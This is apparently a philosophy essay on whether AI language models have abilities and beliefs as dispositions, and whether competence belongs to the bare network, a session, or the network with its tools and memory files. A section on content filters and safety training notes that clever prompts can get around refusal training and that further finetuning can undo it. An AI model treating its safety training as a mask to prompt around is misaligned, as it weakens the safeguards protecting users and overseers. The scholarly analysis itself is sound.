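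It is hard to say whether a missing calculator excuses Ana. The bomb prevents Joe from doing something he could otherwise do, while the calculator supplies something Ana never had. But where calculators are everywhere, she would fail only rarely, much like Joe. The other parts of the stereotype count against her more clearly. If the calculator showed 75,277 as the product of two five-digit numbers, Ben would be surprised, because the answer should have at least nine digits, but Ana might copy it down without noticing the error.

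Schwitzgebel later extended the account to desires, intentions, hopes and other attitudes in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*. He calls it a superficial account. Moore and Botterill explain that a superficial account identifies belief with a pattern in surface phenomena, whereas a "deep" account identifies belief with whatever causes the pattern, such as a stored representation. They reject Schwitzgebel's view in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (2023).

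### Block's lookup-table machine

Block argues against a dispositional account of intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason at all. He starts from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Defining intelligence as a *disposition* to pass this test is better than defining it as actually passing, because a machine might pass by luck or fail for some irrelevant reason. But the definition still depends on the judge, who may be gullible. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words and returning stock replies, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

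Block therefore removes the judge. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that behaviourists can say what makes a series of replies sensible. Intelligence in conversation is then the disposition to reply sensibly to any series of remarks, including remarks that nobody makes. Finally, he replaces "disposition" with "capacity", since a paralysed or uncooperative person may be intelligent without being disposed to reply.

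Block then describes a machine that satisfies the definition. Its programmers imagine every possible conversation of up to an hour, select those in which one party's replies are all sensible, and store them. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and returns the next line. When the person types again, the machine finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. Nobody could build this machine, because even a conversation of ten remarks, with only a thousand possibilities for each, would require about 10<sup>30</sup> stored replies. But Block needs the machine only to be possible in principle. It would reply sensibly to anything, yet he concludes that it would have no intelligence, because the programmers did all the thinking when they chose the conversations.

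The example supports what Block calls psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. The processing need not be like ours. Block imagines Martians whose psychology works quite differently from that of humans, and says it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. But he claims that some ways of producing the right behaviour, including looking it up, do not count as intelligent.

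In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami grants that the machine is unintelligent but argues that the reason lies in its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processing. He compares the machine to a man who woos someone by reciting lines that a friend whispers to him.

Schwitzgebel's account allows a different reply to Block. Block's definition mentions only verbal replies, whereas Schwitzgebel's stereotypes include dispositions to feel surprise and to draw conclusions. A table that only returns lines of text presumably has neither disposition. This reply saves the dispositional account but concedes a point to Ryle's critics, because dispositions to think and feel concern what happens inside the machine, which those critics wanted to bring back into accounts of mind. A dispositionalist could also insist that the machine is intelligent. Block quotes the philosopher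 Michael Dummett, who held that a robot that behaved in all essential ways like a speaker would know the language as much as a human does, however its mechanism worked.

### Two complaints about shallow success

A shallow disposition is a disposition to succeed that depends on an external aid to do much of the task. Ana's disposition to give correct products is shallow because the calculator does the arithmetic. People might also call the lookup-table machine's conversation shallow, but they would mean that it has the wrong kind of basis. The table is inside the machine, so it isn't an external aid.

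The difference is easier to see in a student who memorises answers. Carla's teacher gives her a list of 200 multiplication problems, and she learns the answers by heart. When asked for 48,213 × 27,064, which is on the list, she gives the correct product. An exact duplicate of Carla would give the same answer anywhere, so her disposition is intrinsic by the duplication test. But like Ana, she doesn't work out the product. A fourth person, Dan, could read the product from a printed sheet.

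| Person | Where the answer comes from | How it comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Ben, who multiplies in his head | Inside him | Calculation |
| Ana, who has a calculator | Outside her | Calculation |
| Carla, who has memorised the list | Inside her | Lookup |
| Dan, who has a printed sheet | Outside him | Lookup |

The complaint about external aids applies to Ana and Dan, and the complaint about the wrong kind of basis applies to Carla and Dan. If a calculator implant counted as part of Ana, giving her one would answer only the complaint about external aids. Taking away every aid in the room wouldn't answer the complaint about Carla, since she isn't using any.

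A dispositionalist can reply that Carla lacks a disposition Ben has, and that we can discover this without looking inside her. If asked for 48,214 × 27,064, which is not on the list, Ben can answer and Carla can't. She could memorise more, but there are 8.1 billion ordered pairs of five-digit numbers. Even if she learned them all, she couldn't multiply six-digit numbers or explain her working. The reply fails only against something like Block's machine, whose table also covers the follow-up questions. Since nobody can build such a table, new problems remain a reasonable test for lookup in people and in actual AI systems.

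On Schwitzgebel's approach, Ana may simply be an in-between case. This is a fair description, but it does little to help someone decide whether to hire her as a bookkeeper for an office without calculators.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider whether language models are like Carla. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, which researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. Games of Othello can open in four ways. The researchers excluded all games with one of these openings from the training data, and the model played them as well as the others, which it could not have done by recalling games. A separate program, using only the network's internal activity, classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. The network therefore seems to keep track of the board.

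But other researchers suggest that Othello-GPT uses thousands of narrow rules to choose its next move from the board. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that this might make its behaviour less like that of a mind. Such a system falls between Carla and Ben, which suggests that having the wrong kind of basis is a matter of degree.

### The dispositions of objects and the abilities of agents

Kasirzadeh and McGeer use Ryle's distinctions to sort AI systems by how they come to have their dispositions. Fragility is an object-centred disposition, which a glass has simply because of how it is made. Agent-centred abilities, such as playing chess, take practice, which involves attempting the task and adjusting in response to feedback. In people and animals, these abilities fade without use. A dog that nobody tells to sit will eventually stop responding to the command.

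According to Kasirzadeh and McGeer, a chess program that follows hand-written rules has only object-centred dispositions. If an opponent finds a way to beat it, the same moves will beat it again the next day. A reinforcement learning system, by contrast, tries out actions and adjusts to rewards and penalties. Because it has to work to acquire its abilities, Kasirzadeh and McGeer count them as agent-centred. They call these abilities "blended", however, because they differ from human ones: they do not fade when unused, developers can copy them whole into another system, and they may break down under small changes that would not trouble a person.

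Copying raises a difficulty for this view. Kasirzadeh and McGeer accept that a physical duplicate of a skilled creature would have the same skills without having practised, and a fresh copy of a trained network is such a duplicate. Practice may explain how a network acquired an ability, but it cannot be what makes the ability an agent's now, or the copy would lack it. Kasirzadeh and McGeer answer that biological abilities depend on continual use, but this does not apply to a network whose parameters stay fixed.

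Language models fit the scheme awkwardly. Their developers train them to predict text and then usually adjust them using ratings of their answers, so feedback shapes what they can do. But ordinary use leaves the parameters unchanged, so a model can adapt to a correction within a conversation and then start the next one without it. Ryle said of a skilled person that "the agent is still learning", and by that standard a deployed model has something like a skill for the length of one conversation. A harness that saves notes between conversations might make it last longer.

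### Whether language models have stable dispositions to act

Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish having internal representations of the world from having beliefs and desires. They think there is strong evidence that language models have such representations. On nearly every theory, beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act. This requirement is clearest in interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is complex enough and is best explained by them.

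Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a language model can act even though it only produces text. Much human action now takes place in text, they point out, and a person confined to typing could still have beliefs and desires. They also cite experiments in which models played economic games. In one game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. GPT-3 tended to offer more if it had previously played the responder. This looks like a strategy, but it is fairly weak evidence that the model has goals.

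They regard instability as the more serious problem. A small change in a prompt's wording can produce very different behaviour, which makes it hard to see the behaviour as the pursuit of one goal. In Kasirzadeh and McGeer's terms, the disposition may be strong without being robust. A dog that always sits when its owner tells it to, but ignores everyone else, has a disposition like this.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two responses to the problem. Each conversation may create a separate agent, so that a model asked for poetry on Monday and a game of chess on Tuesday produces a poet and a chess player with different goals. Or one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the variation. The second idea is hard to test, because almost any helpful answer would fit it. Goldstein and Levinstein call for more research on how stable models' strategies are when the prompt changes.

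An earlier draft of Goldstein and Levinstein's paper and the version published in 2026 reach the same verdict, that the evidence on dispositions to act is inconclusive. What changed is the evidence. The published version adds coding agents, which break a large task into parts, write and test programs, and try again when a plan fails. Goldstein and Levinstein find it natural to describe such an agent as having beliefs about the code and an intention to finish the job. But they give three reasons for caution:

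- A user's prompt sets the agent's goals.
- Each session begins from a blank slate, so the agent has no lasting beliefs.
- The training that makes models behave well may produce only tendencies that vary with the prompt, as the philosopher Raphaël Millière has argued.

The point about users' prompts seems weak, since an employee whose manager assigns her a task can still want to finish it. The point about blank slates does not apply to agents that keep files from one session to the next. Millière raises another version of the instability problem. He calls such alignment "shallow", but his complaint is about what training puts inside the model, not about external aids.

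### From answering questions to having beliefs

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think this caution is misplaced. They start from the observation that if you ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers that it is Paris. They then argue that anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about the topic, and that whatever knows something believes it. They add that answering is an action, that actions come from intentions, and that anything with intentions has goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent.

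They reply to Block that answering questions is strong evidence of a mind, without claiming that having a mind consists in answering them. If we see Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we reasonably suspect him, even though an innocent man could have ended up there. Similarly, the mere possibility of a lookup-table machine does not show that our evidence about ChatGPT is misleading. A sceptic would have to identify what the machine lacks, show that minds need it, and show that ChatGPT lacks it too.

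Cappelen and Dever's opponents will mostly object to the opening observation, which already describes ChatGPT in mental terms. Cappelen and Dever defend it by claiming that people are right about what has a mind well over 99% of the time. Block took ELIZA as a sign of how easily people are fooled, but Cappelen and Dever reply that ELIZA rarely fooled anyone for long. They mention a company vice-president who called the exchange ridiculous after four of its sentences.

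That record may not carry over to language models. Until recently, almost everything that could hold a long conversation was a person, so people could detect minds reliably just by recognising people. Cappelen and Dever consider this worry in a footnote and answer that we readily credit fictional creatures with minds, however strange their bodies. But authors stipulate that their characters have minds, so fiction cannot show that we would be right about an unfamiliar creature in real life.

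Even if the argument works, it doesn't show whether the beliefs belong to the network or to ChatGPT as a whole, because people observe the whole system, including the software around the network. Having knowledge also doesn't establish competence. Ana can know a product by reading it off her calculator, without multiplying anything herself.

### An agent whose memories are in a file

Suppose a language model runs a household assistant that helps a man plan a dinner over several days. On Monday he mentions that a guest is allergic to peanuts. The harness saves a text file recording the allergy and a plan to buy fish on Thursday, and copies the file into the prompt at the start of each new session. On Thursday the assistant reminds the man to buy fish, and when he asks for a sauce, it suggests one without peanuts. We would naturally say that the assistant remembered the allergy. The memory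 could belong to the model, to Thursday's session, or to the whole agent, including the file.

Goldstein and Levinstein explain that questions about representation mainly concern language models, while questions about dispositions to act mainly concern the chatbots built on them. They also suggest that a model's standing beliefs, if it has any, are in its parameters, and its current ones are in the network's activity while it runs. That makes the model a good candidate for believing that Paris is the capital of France, since it will say so in any ordinary session.

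The model is a poor candidate for believing that the guest is allergic. Its parameters didn't change on Monday, and the same model may be helping thousands of other people plan dinners with peanuts. On its own, the model is disposed to avoid peanuts if the prompt mentions an allergy, just as Ana is disposed to answer correctly if handed a calculator. If someone deletes the file, the model doesn't change, but it may suggest a dish with peanuts in the next session.

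Thursday's session does better, since it has the note in its prompt and acts on it. This fits the suggestion that each conversation is a separate agent. But the belief would then disappear when the session ended, nobody would remember the allergy between sessions, and a new believer would appear on Friday with the same belief.

Treating the whole agent as the believer avoids that gap. The agent keeps its disposition to avoid peanuts overnight because the file is still there and the harness will load it. It might keep the disposition even if the developer replaced the network with a newer one that could read the note equally well. The case resembles the much-discussed example of Otto, who relies on a notebook in place of memory. The disposition is shallow relative to the network because it depends on a file outside the network, but that file is part of the whole agent.

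Cappelen and Dever cite a manuscript by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini on whether language agents, which combine a model with components of this kind, might be easier to understand in terms of human psychology than a model alone. The file gives that idea some support because it supplies lasting plans and memories, which were missing from the coding agents that Goldstein and Levinstein describe. But a longer memory does not by itself make behaviour stable, and a network that responds differently to the same note from day to day would still be a poor candidate for having beliefs.

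The choice of bearer could also matter morally. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the view that whether a being is harmed depends partly on whether its desires are satisfied. If each conversation is a separate agent, a desire to win at chess belongs to the conversation with the game in it, and only that conversation could have the desire frustrated. If all conversations share one goal of pleasing the user, the desire would belong to something that outlasts them. If plans in a file count as desires, they would belong to the whole agent. Goldstein and Levinstein do not draw these conclusions, and they allow that full consciousness may also be necessary. Cappelen and Dever set consciousness aside and leave the ethical consequences of their view for later work.

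## The view that competence belongs to the model alone

In the dinner example, the network reads the note about peanuts and chooses a sauce, while the file supplies the fact that the guest is allergic. On one view, only the network's part counts as the AI's competence, and the file, the harness and any tools are just the setting in which the network exercises it. Good light is likewise part of the setting in which a person exercises her ability to read.

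### Why some questions need the unaided model

In *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, Trott separates "vanilla" language models, which only predict text, from software that connects such a model to a calculator, a search engine or other programs. One of his reasons for doing so concerns theory of mind, the ability to represent what other people believe and want. Researchers disagree about how much of it comes from exposure to language. If a model trained only on text behaves as though it has theory of mind, that supports the view that language alone is enough. If the model needs a separate working-memory program to do so, language may not be enough. A test of the combined system cannot distinguish these possibilities.

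Someone who reads that language models are good at arithmetic might build a maths tutor around a model without a calculator, when the results came from a model with one. Trott cites the computational linguist Tal Linzen, who holds that a language model combined with a Python interpreter is no longer a language model.

These arguments show that only some questions are about the unaided model. A school that buys the maths tutor, for example, needs to know how well the whole product works. Trott does not take sides between the two kinds of system. Concluding that competence belongs to the model alone requires a further argument.

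The best candidate argument for this view is that a capacity should survive a change of setting. Harding and Sharadin use the example of Kevin, who can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. Kevin makes mistakes when he is distracted or the light is poor, but he does not lose his ability each time and regain it afterwards. The ability depends on what is in his head, which he takes from room to room. A language model's results also vary with its setting, including the wording of the prompt and the sampling procedure. Researchers once improved models' scores on a set of abstract reasoning puzzles by changing how the tokenizer divided the text. Nothing in the network had changed, so it seems natural to say that the network could already do better and that the usual tokenizer had been lowering its scores. Lewis reasoned similarly when he said that the sorcerer's glass stays fragile.

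### Harding and Sharadin's definition of an ability

Harding and Sharadin developed this idea into a full account of model abilities in 2024. They identify a model with the bare network, so the same network running on two chips is one model. They treat everything else as background conditions, including the tokenizer, the sampling procedure, the prompt, content filters and any outside system that runs code the model has written. They regard this boundary as largely a convention, and defend it by arguing that researchers vary all these things while testing what they consider a single model.

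To test for an ability, researchers must also decide what counts as success. In a test of two-digit addition, each question is a pair of numbers, and the model succeeds if it outputs their sum. A prompting strategy turns the pair into an input, such as "What is 23 + 34?"

An obvious proposal is that a model can do a task if there are some background conditions in which it reliably succeeds. A model that fails with one prompt can then still count as able to do the task if it reliably succeeds with another. Requiring reliability excludes success by luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It would occasionally give the right answer to any question, but it would be wrong to say that it can answer questions.

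This proposal still credits models with abilities they lack. Kevin might sort a set of vases perfectly because he has memorised their labels, or because he is separating worn vases from pristine ones and the forgeries all happen to be worn. Similarly, on tests of whether one sentence follows from others, the early language model BERT scored well largely by using shortcuts, such as answering yes when the sentences had enough words in common. Its performance fell on examples where the shortcuts gave wrong answers.

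Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition about what the model is doing when it succeeds. In plain terms, their definition is:

> A model is able to do a task if and only if, under at least one set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across the relevant questions whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task.

As shorthand, they say such a model is "trying" to do the task, though they do not claim that it has intentions. A model can try and fail. For example, one that answers 58 to 23 + 34 and 59 to 24 + 34 may well be trying to add but getting sums that are one too high.

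### Testing whether a model is trying to add

Harding and Sharadin propose testing whether an output is directed at a task by changing the input in two ways. If it is, the output should change when the question changes and stay the same when only something irrelevant changes, such as the phrasing. They compare an ordinary addition question with two trick prompts that can produce the same answer. One is "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" The other tells the model to output a random number between 50 and 60 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The table shows the expected output in each case.

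| Prompt | Original output | Output if 23 becomes 24 | Output if only the phrasing of the sum changes | What the model is doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 57 | 58 | 57 | Adding |
| "Output 57" | 57 | 57 | 57 | Repeating a number |
| "Output a random number" | 57, by luck | A new random number | A new random number | Picking a number |

The model that repeats a number fails the test because its output stays the same after a relevant change, and the model that picks a random number fails because its output varies even when the sum is the same. One can test the rival explanations the same way. If the model is repeating the number it was given, replacing "output 57" with "output 61" should change the answer to 61, while replacing "output" with "say" should make no difference.

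Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the test cannot distinguish between two abilities that would produce the same behaviour in all conditions, and that it is hard to apply to a task like translation, where almost any change to the input is relevant. In such cases researchers may need to examine what happens inside the network.

The full evaluation protocol has four main steps:

1. Decide what counts as doing the task, and generate many questions.
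2. Put each question to the model under several different sets of background conditions.
3. Check whether each output is directed at the task, using a test chosen in advance, and discard the outputs that are not.
4. Conclude that the model has the ability if, under at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds on the questions that remain. Otherwise, conclude that it lacks the ability.

A model that attempted only two questions out of a thousand, and got both right, would have a perfect score on the questions it attempted. Harding and Sharadin therefore advise caution when a model rarely tries. The last step also goes further than the definition supports, because the definition requires only that some suitable conditions exist. No one can try them all, so a negative result may just mean that the researchers did not find the right prompt.

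Under this protocol, giving two models identical prompts may not be a fair comparison, because a prompt that suits one may hinder the other. Harding and Sharadin recommend finding the best conditions for each model and comparing the results. They also distinguish two ways a prompt can help. Worked examples show the model which task to do, so it tries more often. Asking it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed when it tries.

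### Content filters and safety training

Suppose a network can write hate speech, but the company that runs it uses a filter that blocks every such output before anyone sees it. The network and the filter together cannot produce hate speech. Harding and Sharadin hold that the network itself keeps the general ability and lacks only the ability to produce hate speech *when deployed with this filter*. The filter masks the ability, as packing masks the fragility of a glass. Their definition gives this result because the network would succeed under other background conditions, namely those without the filter.

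Safety training is a harder case because it changes the network. Developers often use people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to refuse harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that this mostly affects how often the model tries to produce harmful text, not whether it succeeds when it tries. As evidence, they note that clever prompts can get around the training and that a little further training can undo it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) likewise describes research in which finetuning masked a model's capabilities, but simple changes could reverse the masking.

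But training could be so thorough that no prompt would ever make the model try to write hate speech. Intuitively, the model would have lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin compare it to someone who can't dance on purpose because trying makes her nervous. They suggest that the account could also require a suitable action to be practically available to the model, meaning that the model is reasonably likely to output text that performs the action. A perfectly trained model would fail this requirement, so it would lack the ability. The amended account would then treat filtering and training differently, which seems right because only training changes the network.

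### The calculator as a background condition

The account has more trouble with aids than with obstacles. Suppose a network that gets almost every product of two five-digit numbers wrong is connected to a calculator. When a user asks it to multiply 48,213 by 27,064, it sends the numbers to the calculator and copies out the result, 1,304,836,632. If the user changes the first number to 48,214, the output changes to 1,304,863,696, which is also correct. If the user asks for "the product of" the original numbers instead, the output is the same as before. The network therefore appears to pass the test for trying, and it succeeds reliably. Since the account treats the calculator as a background condition, it implies that the bare network can multiply.

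By the same reasoning, a network connected to a chess engine could play chess better than any human. The network would have these abilities even while running without any tools, because the definition requires only that suitable conditions exist. Under this definition, Ana would still be able to multiply on a desert island, whereas on McKitrick's account she loses her ability to give correct products when her calculator's battery dies. Her ability would also be intrinsic by the duplication test if we accepted this definition.

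Under the definition, one gets around a mask such as a content filter by looking for conditions in which nothing blocks the model. This causes the trouble, because a search through all possible conditions will also turn up some in which a tool does the task. The tool is then a mimic, like the angel that shatters the chalice. The clause about trying excludes some mimics, but it concerns the model's goal, not how the model reaches it. Someone who takes a taxi is trying to get to the airport even though the driver does the driving. In the same sense, a network that sends two numbers to a calculator is trying to find their product.

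### Ways to exclude the calculator

One response is to restrict which background conditions count. Harding and Sharadin do this when they discuss what a model can do in a particular product, where most of the conditions are fixed and the user controls only the prompt. Under this restriction, the network counts as able to multiply in a product that includes a calculator, but not in one that lacks it. The network would then gain or lose the ability whenever the company switched the calculator on or off, and the model-only view was supposed to avoid this kind of instability.

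A different restriction would exclude conditions that give the model the answer. Harding and Sharadin already want to exclude prompts that let a model succeed by repeating what the user told it. Suppose a prompt states the product of 48,213 and 27,064 and then asks for it. To test for copying, one can change the numbers in the question but not the stated product. A model that only copies will give the old product, which is now wrong.

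One could test the calculator case similarly by replacing the calculator's result with 75,277 before it reaches the network. The network would presumably output 75,277 even though the question had not changed, so its output would depend on something other than the numbers in the question. This seems to exclude the calculator. However, Harding and Sharadin consider only changes that the model could meet in actual use, and a working calculator would never return 75,277 for this question. The test would also exclude too much. If Ben worked out the product on paper and someone secretly altered his partial results, he would also get the wrong answer, yet he can multiply. The relevant difference is that Ben produced the partial results himself.

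The line between giving a model a hint and doing the task for it is also hard to draw. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) used tests of theory of mind to study harnesses meant to transfer capabilities from stronger models to weaker ones. On average, the eight strongest harnesses for the small model GPT-5.4-mini corrected 83% of the answers it had got wrong without help and spoiled 7% of those it had got right. The harnesses worked when their builders could turn recurring patterns in the questions into fixed rules, skills, routing logic or constrained prompts. A constrained prompt is a kind of hint, but a fixed rule may do some of the reasoning for the model, and a single harness can contain both.

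A more promising response is to require the model to do the task itself. Harding and Sharadin allow researchers to define success partly by what happens inside the network, so one could say that a model multiplies only if the answer comes from its own processing, including any partial results it has written down. This would treat "able to multiply" like "fragile" rather than "lethal", and would exclude the calculator but allow the scratchpad.

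Proponents of this requirement need to specify what kind of processing is enough. Van Duijn and colleagues describe evidence that language models do arithmetic using a "bag of heuristics", in which many separate rules each handle a narrow range of numerical patterns. If multiplying requires following a general method, a network like this may not be able to multiply even when it gets the answers right without help. If multiplying requires only that the answers come from the network's parameters, a network that has memorised a list of products can multiply the numbers on the list.

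The last response is based on Harding and Sharadin's suggestion that when the software around a network becomes especially complex, it seems appropriate to treat it as a change to the model's architecture, which creates a new model. One could then say that the network and the calculator form a new model that can multiply, while the original network still can't. But complexity is a poor guide here, because a calculator is among the simplest tools and does all the arithmetic, while an elaborate harness that keeps notes and retries failed steps might do none. More importantly, anyone who gives this response accepts that the competence belongs to the network and the calculator together, and only changes what "model" refers to.

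Requiring the model to do the task itself seems the best way to defend the view, since it keeps both the stability of abilities and the judgement that the bare network cannot multiply. The network can still contribute under this requirement. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what people can do *using* it. An inexperienced programmer, for instance, might be able to create malware using a model that could not create it alone. Similarly, a network may be able to find products using a calculator, and this is a real ability of the network.

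Models differ in how well they use tools. *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (2026) gave four models tools for diagnosing failures, ranging from basic tools to ones that did more of the analysis. Adding tools that analysed the evidence helped all four models identify the type of failure, but the weakest model's score rose by only 4.3 percentage points, while the strongest model's rose by 23. A tool that does more of the analysis helps only if the model can call it properly and use its output.

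### Factors that hide a competence

A defender of the model-only view also has to explain why an unaided model's failure may not show that it lacks an ability. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet the standard for a task under ideal conditions. They argue that researchers are quick to doubt that a model's success shows competence, but slow to doubt that its failure shows incompetence. Their name for this mistake is auxiliary oversight, because it overlooks auxiliary factors, which affect performance without being part of the competence. They describe three kinds:

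- **Extra demands in the task.** One can ask a model whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is better English, or one can simply check which sentence it gives a higher probability. Hu and Frank found that the second method often gives better results. The question requires the model to make an explicit judgement about grammar, which is more than keeping track of grammar.
- **Limits on computation.** A student may be unable to solve a problem in her head but solve it at once with pen and paper. Language models, likewise, often do better when they can write out intermediate steps.
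- **Interference within the network.** Researchers trained small networks on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. Even after a network had developed a general method, answers it had memorised earlier continued to impair its performance on new problems until further training removed them.

A model's computation can be limited without limiting what it writes. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can process its internal state repeatedly before it produces a word. In one test, the model had to fill in the blank in a sentence about someone who was putting glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because the ____ "were too big". With the same parameters throughout, the model preferred "jars" after only a few rounds of processing and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

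Auxiliary factors can also make comparisons with people unfair. In one study, people did better than language models on sentences with deeply nested clauses, but the people had instructions, training and feedback, while the models had no examples. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) raises the related worry that researchers may excuse people's mistakes as performance errors but hold models to a near-perfect standard. It suggests that if people's competence is closer to their performance than linguists usually assume, people's mistakes should count as well.

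Millière and Rathkopf also reject the assumption that a competent system must work the way people do. A network that has learned a general method for addition can be competent even if no human adds that way, but a large table of memorised sums would not be competent, because it would not help with new cases. Harding and Sharadin are more lenient about complete tables. They think if Kevin had memorised every Ming vase, it would be fair to say he can detect forgeries.

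### When an aid reveals an ability and when it adds one

Pen and paper seem to reveal what the student can do, while a calculator seems to do something she cannot. Millière and Rathkopf offer a way to explain the difference. They call an obstacle auxiliary if it worsens performance and is independent of the competence in question. More precisely, the parts of the system that cause the failure should be different from those that explain its successes. Removing such an obstacle reveals an ability the system already has.

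They apply this to a dispute about letter puzzles. If ABC becomes ABE, then MNO should become MNQ, because the last letter moves forward two places. Language models do well on puzzles like this, but Lewis and Mitchell found that the models do worse when the alphabet is scrambled. For example, if the scrambled alphabet begins T, G, K, A, R, P and TGK becomes TGR, then GKA should become GKP. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled puzzles require counting places in the alphabet, which the models do badly without a Python interpreter.

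If Webb and colleagues are right, giving the model an interpreter to count with reveals its ability to reason by analogy. But if the test were about counting, the same interpreter would add to the model's ability. Whether an aid reveals an ability or adds to it therefore depends on which ability one is testing. For example, a calculator can reveal that a student understands physics in a physics exam, but in an arithmetic exam it would do the arithmetic for the student.

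The letter puzzles remain hard to settle because people must also keep track of how far to move along the alphabet. One might therefore think that keeping track of places is part of solving the puzzle. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) has a way of measuring how much a prerequisite like this matters. It defines a model's capability on a task X as the probability of success when researchers put the prerequisites into a chosen state *a*:

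> Cap(X; *a*) = P(success on X | do(prerequisites = *a*))

The model's "natural" capability is its success rate without help, and its "intrinsic" capability is its success rate when researchers supply the correct prerequisites. Here "intrinsic" means separate from the listed prerequisites, which differs from its meaning in the duplication test. For the letter puzzles, researchers would compare the model's success rate with and without the correct letter positions. A large difference would show that counting was the obstacle, but not whether counting is a prerequisite for the task or part of it.

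*STaD* (2026) gives models the results of intermediate steps in maths and reasoning problems, which helped them solve more problems, particularly in the harder sets. *STaD* does not treat this as an improvement in the models' capability. If a model succeeds once it has the result of a step, that suggests it lacked the skill for that step but could do the rest.

Step-by-step writing is a less clear case than pen and paper. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical results showing that, for many problems with several dependent steps, a standard language model cannot find the answer in a single run of the network. In theory, each additional token it writes lets it solve more. So if the model is just the bare network, only repeated runs of it have the capacity to solve these problems. A defender of the model-only view can reply that the surrounding software just feeds the network's own output back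 to it. Everything in the written steps came from the network or the question, unlike a calculator's result.

How much a tool adds also depends on whether the model could have worked out the result without it. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) argues that a model without tools can reproduce an unpredictable result, such as a search engine's, only by guessing it token by token. The more unpredictable the result, the less likely the guess is to succeed. The product of two numbers is different because the numbers determine it, so in principle a model could calculate it in writing. But if there is a limit on how much the model can write, the working might not fit, and a calculator would then let the model give answers it could not otherwise have reached.

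A simple check is whether the aid provides something different for each question. The instruction to think step by step is the same whatever the two numbers are, so it can't contain their product, whereas a calculator supplies the product of each pair. This check is useful but not decisive, because a chapter on long multiplication in the prompt would also be the same for every question, yet it might teach the model a method it did not have.

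The same issue arises when the aid is a change to the network itself. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) distinguish latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which require training. Steering adjusts the network's internal activity as it runs, without changing its parameters. They compared a larger model's internal activity with and without step-by-step reasoning, then applied the difference to a smaller model. The smaller model's accuracy on a set of maths problems rose from 8.0% to 20.1%. The adjustment came from another model but did not contain answers to particular problems, so the smaller model must already have had much of what it needed.

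Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a latent capability and an absent one can look identical before training, since the model may fail equally often in both cases. They propose measuring how much useful information a model absorbs from its training examples:

> absorbed information = Σᵢ (loss on example i before training on it − average loss of the final model on new examples)

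The loss is the number of bits needed to encode the right answer using the model's predictions, so a surprising answer has a high loss. A small amount of data may be enough to bring out a latent capability, whereas an absent capability must be learned from the data. But one example can sometimes remove a great deal of uncertainty by settling which of several rules applies. A large improvement from a single example may therefore mean only that the example identified the task.

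*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares two saved versions of the same language model that both got 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems right. After the same training, which rewarded correct answers, the best run of one version reached 8.5% and the best run of the other reached 55%. In another experiment, an earlier and a later version trained on identical responses with identical rewards, which were assigned at random and so carried no information about which answers were correct. The later version started at 13.5% and improved by an average of 4.5 or 13.7 percentage points, depending on which version had written the responses. The earlier one started at 2.5% and improved by 0.6 or 2.9 points. One run of the later version reached 80%, but the averages are better evidence, because identifying the best run requires knowing the right answers.

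Mao and colleagues use the term "reachability" for what a model can attain through further training, and they use it to study capabilities the model has but does not fully use. On Harding and Sharadin's account, however, training creates a new model, so what the trained model can do is at most indirect evidence about the original. Reachability may be closer to what Vetter calls an iterated potentiality, such as that of someone who has never played the violin but would learn quickly.

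## The view that competence belongs to the model together with its surroundings

If a network can multiply only with a calculator, the competence may belong to the two together. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, argue that intelligence always belongs to a combination of this sort. On their view, a person, animal or AI system is intelligent only together with parts of its surroundings, such as its tools, its language and the other agents it deals with. They call the combination an agent-in-context.

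They define the agent itself minimally, as a policy that turns situations and rewards into actions, plus whatever carries out the policy. In a chatbot, the agent would roughly be the network and the sampling procedure, while prompts, tools and memory files would belong to the context.

### The argument from changing contexts

The argument has four steps:

1. Intelligence is a disposition to perform tasks successfully.
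2. An agent generally does not perform equally well when its context changes.
3. If a thing would fail at a task when the occasion arose, it does not have the disposition to do that task.
4. An agent without a suitable context would fail, so the disposition belongs to the agent and the context together.

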